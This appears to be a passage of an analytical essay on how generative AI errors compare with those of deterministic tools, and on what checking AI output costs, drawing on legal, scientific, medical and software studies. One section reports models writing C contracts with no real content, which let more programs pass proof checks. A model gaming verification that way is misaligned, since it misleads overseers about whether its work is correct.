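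For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three such tools that spring. They had registered the questions with an outside organization beforehand, so they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
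|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about a sixth |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about a sixth |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | a third |

The study didn't measure keyword search, so it can't show which method leads lawyers to make more mistakes. The questions were deliberately hard and the tools have changed since, so its error rates don't describe ordinary use today. The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. When asked about the opinions of a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge.

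LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. A program can enforce a narrow version of that promise by checking that each linked case exists. But the answer about the fictional judge would pass this check, since the case is real. Somebody has to read the case to see the error, and even then experts may disagree. When a second lawyer labelled 48 of the answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, the labels matched the originals 85.4% of the time.

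An automatic filter may have made Westlaw's answers harder to check. The answers sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases flagged as bad law. Such a filter prevents one known type of error, citing an overruled case, but it leaves in the false statement and removes the reference that would have exposed it.

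### Scanners that changed digits and spreadsheets that changed genes

Conventional software can also make silent, plausible errors for years. In July 2013 David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and noticed that, in the scan, a large room was labelled as about 14 square metres and the smaller room next to it as about 22. The machine had replaced some numbers with other legible numbers. One label changed from 21.11 to 14.13, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*. In a table of costs, 65 had become 85.

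Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, traces this to the compression software. To save space, the machine cut each page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, and stored one patch for each group. If a 6 landed in a group represented by an 8, the stored page showed a crisp 8 in its place. Character recognition was switched off, so it could not have caused the errors.

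The bug had gone unnoticed for eight years on hundreds of thousands of machines. Its errors didn't always repeat, either. One scanner model made the same substitutions every time it scanned the plan, while another made different ones each time, probably because no two scans of a page have exactly the same pixels.

Xerox at first told customers that the factory settings were safe, but two days later Kriesel reproduced the fault with compression at the factory level and resolution above it. Xerox then confirmed that the fault could occur in all compression modes.

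Once engineers knew the cause, they could remove the whole class of errors by switching off the patch matching. The first software updates came out 29 days after Kriesel's discovery. A company could also use the machine's model and the scan date to identify which of its documents were suspect. But nobody could repair the old scans, because the machine had discarded the original patches, so the correct numbers were lost if the paper no longer existed.

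The gene-name errors were better known and lasted longer. Microsoft Excel converts entries that look like dates into dates, so the gene SEPT2 becomes "2-Sep" and MARCH1 becomes "1-Mar". Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, note that researchers described the problem in 2004. They found it in 704 of 3,597 articles with gene lists in Excel files, about a fifth. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, repeated the search on articles from 2014 to 2020 and found the errors in 3,436 of 11,117, or 30.9%. The yearly share had barely changed, so publicity about the first search seems to have made little difference.

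Searching a column of gene names for dates and long numbers finds most of these errors. Abeysooriya and colleagues opened every flagged file by hand and found that only 34 of the 3,470 flagged articles were false alarms. Excel treats the same entry the same way under the same settings, so they could also test names before anybody used them. They imported about seven million names of genes from animals, plants, fungi and other organisms from a public database, and Excel changed 1,544 of them. No comparable test could list the false sentences a language model might write.

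The rule missed some cases at first. The earlier search overlooked names converted into five-digit numbers, which is how spreadsheets store dates, and these accounted for 15.7% of the affected files in a later sample. Other conversions depended on language settings. In a few papers AGO2 had become "Aug-02", apparently because the program was set to a language such as Italian, where August is *agosto*. A list of vulnerable names drawn up on an English-language computer would omit AGO2.

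Repair is mostly mechanical. A web tool described in *Gene Updater* corrected 78.6% of the affected files in a sample from June 2022. The rest contained "Mar-01" or "Mar-02" without a further identifier, and "Mar-01" could have been MARC1 or MARCH1. To prevent such errors, the committee that names human genes has changed the names, so that MARCH1 is now MARCHF1.

### Whether the contrast is overdrawn

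These cases support the serious objection that deterministic tools can also fail in ways people don't foresee. Before 2013 hardly anybody would have listed "replaces a 6 with an 8" among the ways a photocopier can fail. A large program has so many parts and settings that its makers can't foresee every fault. Deterministic tools also carry out people's mistakes faithfully. Abeysooriya and colleagues cite research that found errors in 0.9% to 1.9% of the formula cells in business spreadsheets. At the lower rate, if errors were independent, a sheet with 200 formulas would have an 84% chance of containing at least one error.

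Generative errors have patterns too. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected Whisper's most common hallucinations in a "Bag of Hallucinations", which software can use to recognize and delete them. These hallucinations include subtitle-style phrases, fillers and marks for applause, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Where they occur is also partly predictable, because the risk is higher in recordings with long pauses. If a recording contains no speech, errors are easy to detect because any transcribed text is wrong.

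Developers can also reduce this type of error. *Calm-Whisper* reports cutting it by over 80% on audio without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) lowered the rate for Whisper large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal state, which slightly reduced its accuracy on speech.

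However, those rates are very different from the error probability stated for Miller–Rabin. An earlier test of the same Whisper model found invented text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, less than half of Aparin's starting figure. Each number describes one collection of sounds, and neither sets an upper limit on the risk for a new recording. The hallucination rates that developers publish for chat models have the same limitation.

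Text that Whisper invents within real speech is harder to catch. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested detectors on hand-checked recordings. Detectors that compared texts found most of the inventions but did worse without a correct transcript to compare with, and someone who already has that transcript doesn't need Whisper. Detectors that used the model's internal state did better.

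The four kinds of predictability come apart in almost every tool:

| Tool | Recurs on the same input | Known type | Predictable place | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller–Rabin, random bases | Not always | Yes | Yes, only among numbers that pass | At most 4<sup>−*k*</sup> |
| Excel with gene names | Yes, with the same settings | Since 2004 | Yes, names that resemble dates | No, but testers can list the names |
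| Xerox scanners before the update | On some models | Since 2013 | Only roughly, mostly small characters | No |
| Whisper | Often not | In part | In part, long pauses | Only rates on test sets |
| Language model, greedy decoding on a deterministic engine | Yes | In part | No | Only rates on test sets |

The distinction between bounded and unbounded errors therefore applies to errors more than to tools. The text Whisper produces from silence is close to a bounded error, and the Xerox fault was unbounded for practical purposes until somebody explained it. But the typical errors of deterministic tools and generative models still differ.

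The errors differ partly because a generative model has a wider range of possible outputs. The Xerox compression could swap a character for a similar one on the same page, but it could not add a paragraph about a patient's medicines. A template can produce only the sentences its programmer wrote. A generative model can write anything, so knowing its usual errors doesn't rule out unusual ones.

The errors also differ in what people can do once they have identified a type. A program can detect the gene-name error from the file alone, and renaming the gene prevents it for everybody. "Misstates what the court held" is also a known type, but a reviewer still has to read the decision to find it. Corrections to a generative model have so far made an error less frequent without eliminating it, and a correction that helps on one kind of input can do harm on another, as the Greek and Arabic pages showed.

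### Errors that nobody recorded

Logs, complaints and press reports contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Kriesel noticed the altered plan because a big room was labelled with a smaller number than its neighbour, and the altered cost table because such tables normally run in ascending order. A wrong digit in a telephone number would not stand out in this way. Nobody knows how many scans the fault altered in eight years. Xerox had no central list of customers, so it was unclear how many machines had received the update.

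Error records are a poor basis for comparing tools because they include only the errors users notice. Suppose one program makes 100 errors a year and users notice 90% of them, while another makes 300 and users notice 20%. The records will show 90 errors for the first and 60 for the second, so the worse program will look better. People probably notice fluent errors least. An invented court case is fairly easy to expose, since a judge can search for it and find nothing, but a citation that reverses a real case's holding looks sound to anyone who doesn't read the case.

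Searches like those for gene names avoid part of this problem because researchers checked the published files without waiting for complaints. But they still found only the errors their rules described. The count covered open-access articles and vertical lists, and it would have missed a gene name that a researcher had mistakenly replaced with another valid one. To estimate the errors that nobody has reported or described, someone has to compare a random sample of outputs with their sources.

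## How much checking each kind of error requires

Comparing outputs with their sources takes a person's time, and that time largely decides whether a generated draft saves any work. A model is worth using only if

$$t_{\text{draft}}+t_{\text{check}}+p\times t_{\text{repair}}<t_{\text{hand}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that a draft has a defect, and the right-hand side is the time the job takes without the model. Suppose a clerk needs 10 minutes to summarize a customer's complaint. A model drafts the summary in 1 minute, and the clerk takes 6 minutes to check it against the complaint. One draft in ten is so bad that the clerk starts again, which takes another 10 minutes. The average time is 1 + 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 8 minutes, so the model saves 2 minutes per complaint.

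Most of those 8 minutes go on checking, so a faster or more accurate model doesn't help much by itself:

| Change to the example | Minutes per complaint |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| The model drafts instantly | 7 |
| The model makes no mistakes, but the clerk still checks everything | 7 |
| Checking takes 2 minutes | 4 |
| Checking takes 9 minutes | 11 |

The formula assumes that the clerk finds every defect. If reviewers catch 80% of defects, 2% of the summaries still go out wrong. The average time also falls to 7.8 minutes, because nobody repairs a defect that nobody found, so a time study that ignored the missed errors would count them as a saving. The model now saves 2.2 minutes per complaint and lets through one error in every 50, which comes to 110 minutes saved per missed error. If a missed error costs more than that to put right later, the clerk would have done better without the model.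 (People make mistakes by hand too. If the clerk's own summaries were wrong 1% of the time, the limit would be 220 minutes.)

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, uses the same formula under the name "try 1 time, then fix it". *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through the figures for GPT-5. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 writes a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders rate it above the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert has to redo the task the other 61% of the time, the average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. If the failed drafts took no time to fix, the speed-up would be 3.56 times. Even instant drafts couldn't raise it above 3.7 without faster review. The hundredfold speed-up in OpenAI's announcement was based only on the model's time.

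If the first draft fails and the expert asks for a second, the expert has to review that one too. If each draft had an independent 39% chance of success, a second try would cut the average time from 360 minutes to 333. But if the second draft always repeated the first one's faults, the average would rise to 429 minutes, longer than the expert would take to do the task alone.

### Checking a sample

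Checking 10,000 summaries at 6 minutes each takes 1,000 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 takes 30 hours. If the true error rate were 1%, the sample would contain no errors only about 4.9% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). If the sample contains no errors, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of items checked.

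An error rate of 1% would still mean 100 errors in the 10,000. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors and find none in a sample of 300, the rate is below about 1.25%, not 1%. Finding a single error in the sample raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%, even with perfect reviewers.

Checking a sample is enough when the losses are small and similar. If the items are color tags in an online shop and a wrong tag costs $5, then 100 errors cost $500, far less than the cost of 970 more hours of checking. A table of 10,000 drug doses should be checked in full, because one misplaced decimal point can kill a patient. Reviewers would have to read 9,500 of the entries to have even a 95% chance of finding a single bad one.

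Invented court cases can also cause losses out of proportion to their number. In a New York trademark lawsuit described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases a lawyer cited in a brief did not exist. He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026, after he repeatedly filed false citations despite warnings, the court entered a default judgment against his client. In October it awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem.

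A colleague who looked up ten of the 60 cases at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If only one of the 60 had been fake, the chance would have been 17%. Sampling is a good way to detect that a process often goes wrong, but a poor way to find one particular error.

A reviewer also learns little from a sample about inputs unlike those in it. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from its approved procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. But when Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site never received a high rating. The tool had learned to look for words such as "sterile"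 from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Some of its deviations should have been rated high.

If the packaging site had supplied 2% of the reports, a random sample of 300 would have included about six of them. Even if all six were rated correctly, the error rate at that site could still be as high as 39%. A company with several sites therefore needs a sample from each, and new samples when the work changes.

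### Errors that recur

Reading reports one at a time had not revealed the error. Once the reviewers knew why the ratings were wrong, they also knew which other ratings to recheck. Knowing the cause also gave the company a way to prevent the error, and it now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

The same approach works for any error that recurs in a recognizable form. Someone finds one instance, writes a rule that finds the others, corrects them all and keeps the original case as a regression test. A regression test is a saved input with a known right answer, which engineers rerun whenever they change the software.

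Suppose 100 of the 10,000 summaries give a date with the day and month reversed. Writing and testing a rule to find them takes 8 hours, and checking the 100 summaries it flags takes another 10. That is 18 hours, compared with 1,000 to read every summary, and the next batch needs only the time to check whatever the rule flags. Reading just 80 summaries would take the same 8 hours as writing and testing the rule, so the rule soon saves time if the error is common enough to be worth looking for.

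The rule can still miss variants. For example, the first search for damaged gene names missed those that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers. Reading a sample after the correction is a sensible way to look for missed variants.

If a reviewer finds that one of 10,000 summaries misstates why a customer was angry, correcting it leaves the other 9,999 as doubtful as before. The work of finding open-ended errors therefore grows with the amount of text, while most of the work of handling a recurring error of a known type is done only once.

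### What repeatable output adds

A regression test on a generative model needs only one run per saved input if the engine is deterministic, but with random sampling on, it needs dozens of clean runs per input to rule out an occasional fault.

Reproducible output also helps people investigate a bad answer. An engineer can reproduce the answer, remove one paragraph of the prompt and know that any difference comes from that change. An auditor can replay a saved request to confirm that the answer on file came from the stated model. Scilife, a company that sells quality-management software, points out that reconstructing a result still depends on keeping the input, output, model version and configuration. Anyone who only wants to know what the model answered can read the stored output without replaying the request.

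Repeatability gives no assurance that a model will handle the next input correctly. If a deterministic model has summarized 100 contracts correctly, running it on them again will produce the same summaries and add no evidence about how it will handle contract 101. That evidence comes from testing the model on a large and varied sample of contracts. The same kind of test works for a model that samples tokens at random, provided that the test conditions match those in which people will use it.

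*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) makes a similar argument about manufacturing medicines. Drug companies already validate processes that vary, such as potency tests that use living cells, by measuring the variation and keeping it within limits. Past tests remain useful as long as the system stays close enough to the one that passed them. Customers of a hosted model can't assume it will, because the provider may update the model without telling them.

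### Turning open-ended errors into bounded ones

Checking is often the part that takes the most work, so having software do some of it can save the most effort. The simplest way is to limit the model to a fixed list of answers. If it may answer only "high", "medium" or "low", it can make just six kinds of mistake, such as answering "low" when the truth is "high". A tester can then use a sample of 300 answers to estimate how often each kind occurs.

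But an answer can be on the list and still be wrong. The deviation tool always returned a valid rating, including for the packaging site. A list without an option such as "cannot determine" also forces the model to guess. Any format check can miss a wrong answer. If a lawyer asks when a contract expires and the model enters the date it was signed, the entry passes the check because it is a valid date.

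#### Quotations and citations

For work based on documents, the model can support each statement with an exact quotation, and a program can search the source for the same string. This catches every invented quotation, as long as the program has the right source. It also raises some false alarms, because a line break or a curly quotation mark can prevent a match.

Looking up whether a cited case exists takes similarly little effort. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports on an appeal in which a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases. The court observed that legal databases have made citations easier than ever to verify, yet the lawyer hadn't checked these two and opposing counsel hadn't noticed the error.

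A genuine quotation can still mislead. If a judgment contains the sentence "We reject the argument that the tenant may withhold rent", a model can quote "the tenant may withhold rent" and pass the string match. It can also leave out an exception that appears two pages later. The reviewer therefore has to read the text around each quotation, although finding the quotation takes seconds. Omissions are harder to catch, because string matching tests only what the model quoted.

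#### Programs

When the work follows rules, the model can write a program to do it. Suppose 10,000 invoices need their totals converted to euros. If the model converts each total itself, any result could be wrong in its own way. If it writes a conversion program, the program will treat all invoices of the same form alike, so a person could review it once in five hours instead of spending weeks checking the results.

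The reviewer has to consider what the program will do with unusual inputs, such as a refund or an invoice in two currencies. A mistake in the program may also affect thousands of invoices, though it is then easier to notice and correct. And this method doesn't suit tasks whose rules nobody can write down, such as judging whether a complaint is justified.

*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes Artisan, a system in which a model writes code to reproduce tables of results. With a cheap model, DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, Artisan succeeded on 19 of 60 tasks at an average of $0.05 per task, or about 16 cents in model fees per success. With GPT-5.1, the average was $0.45 per task. A low success rate is tolerable here because each result can be checked against a known table, whereas most office work has no known answer to check against. Someone should still read the code,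 because a program that merely printed the expected numbers would also match the table.

#### Proofs

The strictest check is a formal proof. Someone writes a specification, which states mathematically what a program must do. The model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and separate software checks the proof. People don't have to trust the model, because the checker rejects a faulty proof however convincing it looks. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input.

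Checking a program against its specification can't show that the specification is what the user wanted. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that replaces every number with zero would satisfy this specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

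This happens when models write the specifications. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) had models write C programs along with contracts, which are specifications attached to parts of a program. Switching models could increase both the number of programs that passed the proof software and the number of contracts that had no real content. Counting only successful proofs would have made such a model look better than it was.

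Writing a good specification may now be harder than writing the proof. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix real software problems with machine-checked proofs. Once the model had a specification, requiring a proof changed the number of tokens it used by less than 6%, partly because it was already using the proof software without being told to.

People can review a specification more easily if the model first fills in a structured description of it. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) tried this with security protocols, the rules by which computers exchange secret messages. Before any proof, people corrected the model's list of what each message contained and what each party knew. They made an average of 72 to 90 corrections per protocol with DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama models, and 0.7 with GPT-5.5. Even with GPT-5.5, reviewers still have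 to read the whole description to find the occasional mistake. These counts also leave out any mistakes the reviewers missed.

### Rules on deterministic and generative models

The European Union's rules for making medicines, called good manufacturing practice (GMP), may soon treat deterministic and generative models differently. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international scheme of medicine inspectorates, began consulting on a draft annex on artificial intelligence. For critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, *Annex 22* covers models that stay fixed during use and return identical outputs for identical inputs. Models that might not do so "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft applies the same exclusion to generative AI and large language models. It would allow companies to use generative models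 for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The draft excludes language models on the grounds that their output varies. But it also excludes a language model with greedy decoding on a deterministic engine, which returns identical outputs for the same input. A better reason would be that language models' errors are open-ended. The draft's suggested measures, such as the share of faulty products that a model correctly rejects, suit a choice between "accept" and "reject" and are much harder to apply to a page of prose.

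Under the draft, a company must test even a deterministic model. It must describe the full range of inputs and test the model on data that the model's developers never used, with enough examples in each subgroup. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The company should consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low, and must watch for changes in the inputs after deployment. If the company tests less because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's consistency and may have to review every output.

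ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, objects that the exclusion will hold back innovation. It wants companies to be allowed to use generative models in critical work after rigorous evaluation. Drapeau notes that several of the draft's tests are hard to pass with a purchased language model, even if its output is repeatable. For example, a customer can't prove that the test documents were absent from the training data. He also doubts that most companies have measured the error rate of the human process they want to replace.

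The final annex may drop the exclusion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors are drafting the annex, invited experts to a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. In the workshop announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models and how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect hallucinations. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. The draft had received about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission. As of November 4, 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft.

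Regulators can act on poor checking without a special rule for AI. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The letter cited an existing quality-control regulation.

American lawyers likewise must verify their citations whatever tool they use. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires them to read the authorities they rely on to confirm that these exist and are valid. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes an October 2026 ruling in which a Brooklyn judge found that a lawyer had violated the rule by citing one invented case. The judge imposed no sanction, since punishment under the rule is discretionary. At 15 minutes per case, a brief with 60 citations requires 15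 hours of reading, and reading only a sample doesn't satisfy the rule.

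## What studies of reviewers have found

The break-even example assumed that a clerk catches a fixed share of errors, regardless of the number or quality of the drafts. Real reviewers may behave differently when there are more drafts or the drafts are better. Most studies of reviewers measure either the time they spend or the errors they miss, and few measure both for the same people.

### Code review at one software company

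A software developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

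By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company also had more developers, so the total volume was 3.1 times as high, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing code. The table applies the study's percentages to that growth, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
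| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month, before and after. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comments. Such an approval can mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or barely looked at it. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

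The available signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged went from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the study did not count defects or outages. The AI-written code may have been as good as the old code, the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the code may still contain faults that nobody has noticed.

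AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This elapsed time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anybody spent reading.

Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the study can't establish the exact size of the gain. The researchers prefer an estimate of 1.46 times, which excludes changes that affected the whole company in the same month. They regard the company as a favorable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools.

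### From more code to more software

If review limits how much code a company can use, finished software should increase less than code does. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers with the full set of tools recorded 180% more commits (saved changes to the code), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (the packaged versions that people install).

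They explain the gap with a model in which each stage of the work combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. As an illustration, let *X* be the AI output that reaches a stage and *H* the human effort there, and give them equal weight:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

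The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If *X* and *H* are both 1, the stage produces 1. If *X* rises to 2.8 while people do no more than before, output rises by 24%. An unlimited *X* would raise it by only 26%.

The study infers the human bottleneck from this pattern and does not time any reviewers. The pattern could also arise because developers start more private experiments that they never mean to release, or because AI tools use more lines of code to do the same job. The study does not cover software that companies write for internal use, and it does not measure quality directly. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months did not, which could mean that the extra apps are poor or that people take time to find them.

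### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes the case.

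Charlotin's database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By November 23, 2026, it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, so fake citations that nobody noticed aren't counted.

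The total therefore depends on at least three unknown numbers: how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those contain invented material, and what share of that material ends up in a decision that Charlotin finds. Suppose that in one year people prepare 100,000 filings with AI, 1% contain an invented case, and 20% of those reach the database, which gains 200 entries. If people prepare 300,000 such filings the next year, 0.5% contain an invented case, and 40% of those reach the database, it gains 600 entries, three times as many, even though the error rate has halved.

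A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But the database now lists 944 cases from before 2026, and in mid-December 2025 it listed only 690. Most of the other 254 must have come to light later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

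The mix of errors is also uncertain. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarizes an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases, which classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations. Misdescriptions are harder to detect than invented cases, so they probably make up more than 26% of the errors that lawyers and litigants file.

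We also can't tell from the count who makes the most mistakes. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers in October 2026. Nobody can turn those figures into rates without knowing how many filings each group prepared with AI. National tallies also differ in what they include. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports at least 25 affected cases in 2026 from a search of published judgments, while Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts confirmed and suspected cases across the UK.

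Court records show that some of the checking has moved to the courts. In August 2026, the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court said that people without lawyers were filing better-written documents with more fictitious references. According to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), she said that courts now have to verify the references one by one.

#### Counts with a denominator

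A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University was able to measure a rate of invented references in scientific papers because it started from the papers instead of from complaints. The team used software to compare 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers with publication databases. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that the software flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts then examined a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious.

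In one audit, the share of papers with a suspect reference rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. In PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, the share rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. The first audit covered only references with a DOI, the identifier publishers assign to articles, so it missed any invented reference without one. It also can't prove that AI wrote the fakes.

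These rates describe papers rather than models, and the published record can get worse while models become more reliable. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, which found that the newest models almost never attribute information to nonexistent sources. Topaz attributes the rise in affected papers to more people using language models, including older ones.

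### Clinicians who edit AI drafts

Many American clinics now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which means only 25% to 35% corrected any given error.

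This was a small simulation in one hospital system. No group of physicians wrote replies unaided, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes they would have made themselves. But it measures the share of errors caught, which usually can't be calculated from records of ordinary practice.

Reviewers have done much better with speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of clinical documentation, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word is usually easier to spot than a fluent false sentence. Omissions are harder still to spot, because the reader has to remember something that isn't on the page.

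AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, now produce both kinds of error. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians labeled 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinated, and 44% of those to be serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a clinician would read about 150 sentences for each serious hallucination. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing a hallucination and an 18% chance of containing a serious one.

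#### Time saved

In the largest time study, which was observational, Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes in time use among 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted AI scribes. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Their total time in the records system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so other tasks there may have taken up some of the saving. These figures include any time clinicians spent checking the notes, but they don't measure how thorough the checking was, and a clinician who signed every note without reading it would save the most time.

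Other studies have found effects in broadly the same direction. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, though the studies' results varied widely and their quality was generally low. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomized trial in which two AI scribes improved clinicians' well-being and one also reduced how heavy their workload felt.

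The result depends on what the AI replaces. In *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, Morey and colleagues compared an AI scribe with human scribes, who write notes for the physician, across 710 emergency visits. They found that physicians using the AI wrote more of the note themselves and spent longer on it.

AI drafting has shown less benefit for replies to patients than for clinical notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, physicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) suggests that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one. That study compared AI replies with real ones, drawing on 146,000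 conversations, so it is weaker evidence about time than a study that timed physicians would be.

A short reply may be a poor task for a draft, because the physician has to read the patient's message and think about the record with or without a draft, and typing three sentences takes little time. Typing is a larger part of the work for a long note.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion in place of one's own judgment. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this by asking 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

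When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right about 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 45%. Experience helped, but even the experts did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with a right one. (The wrong suggestions may have fallen on somewhat harder images, and a rating scale is not a page of text.)

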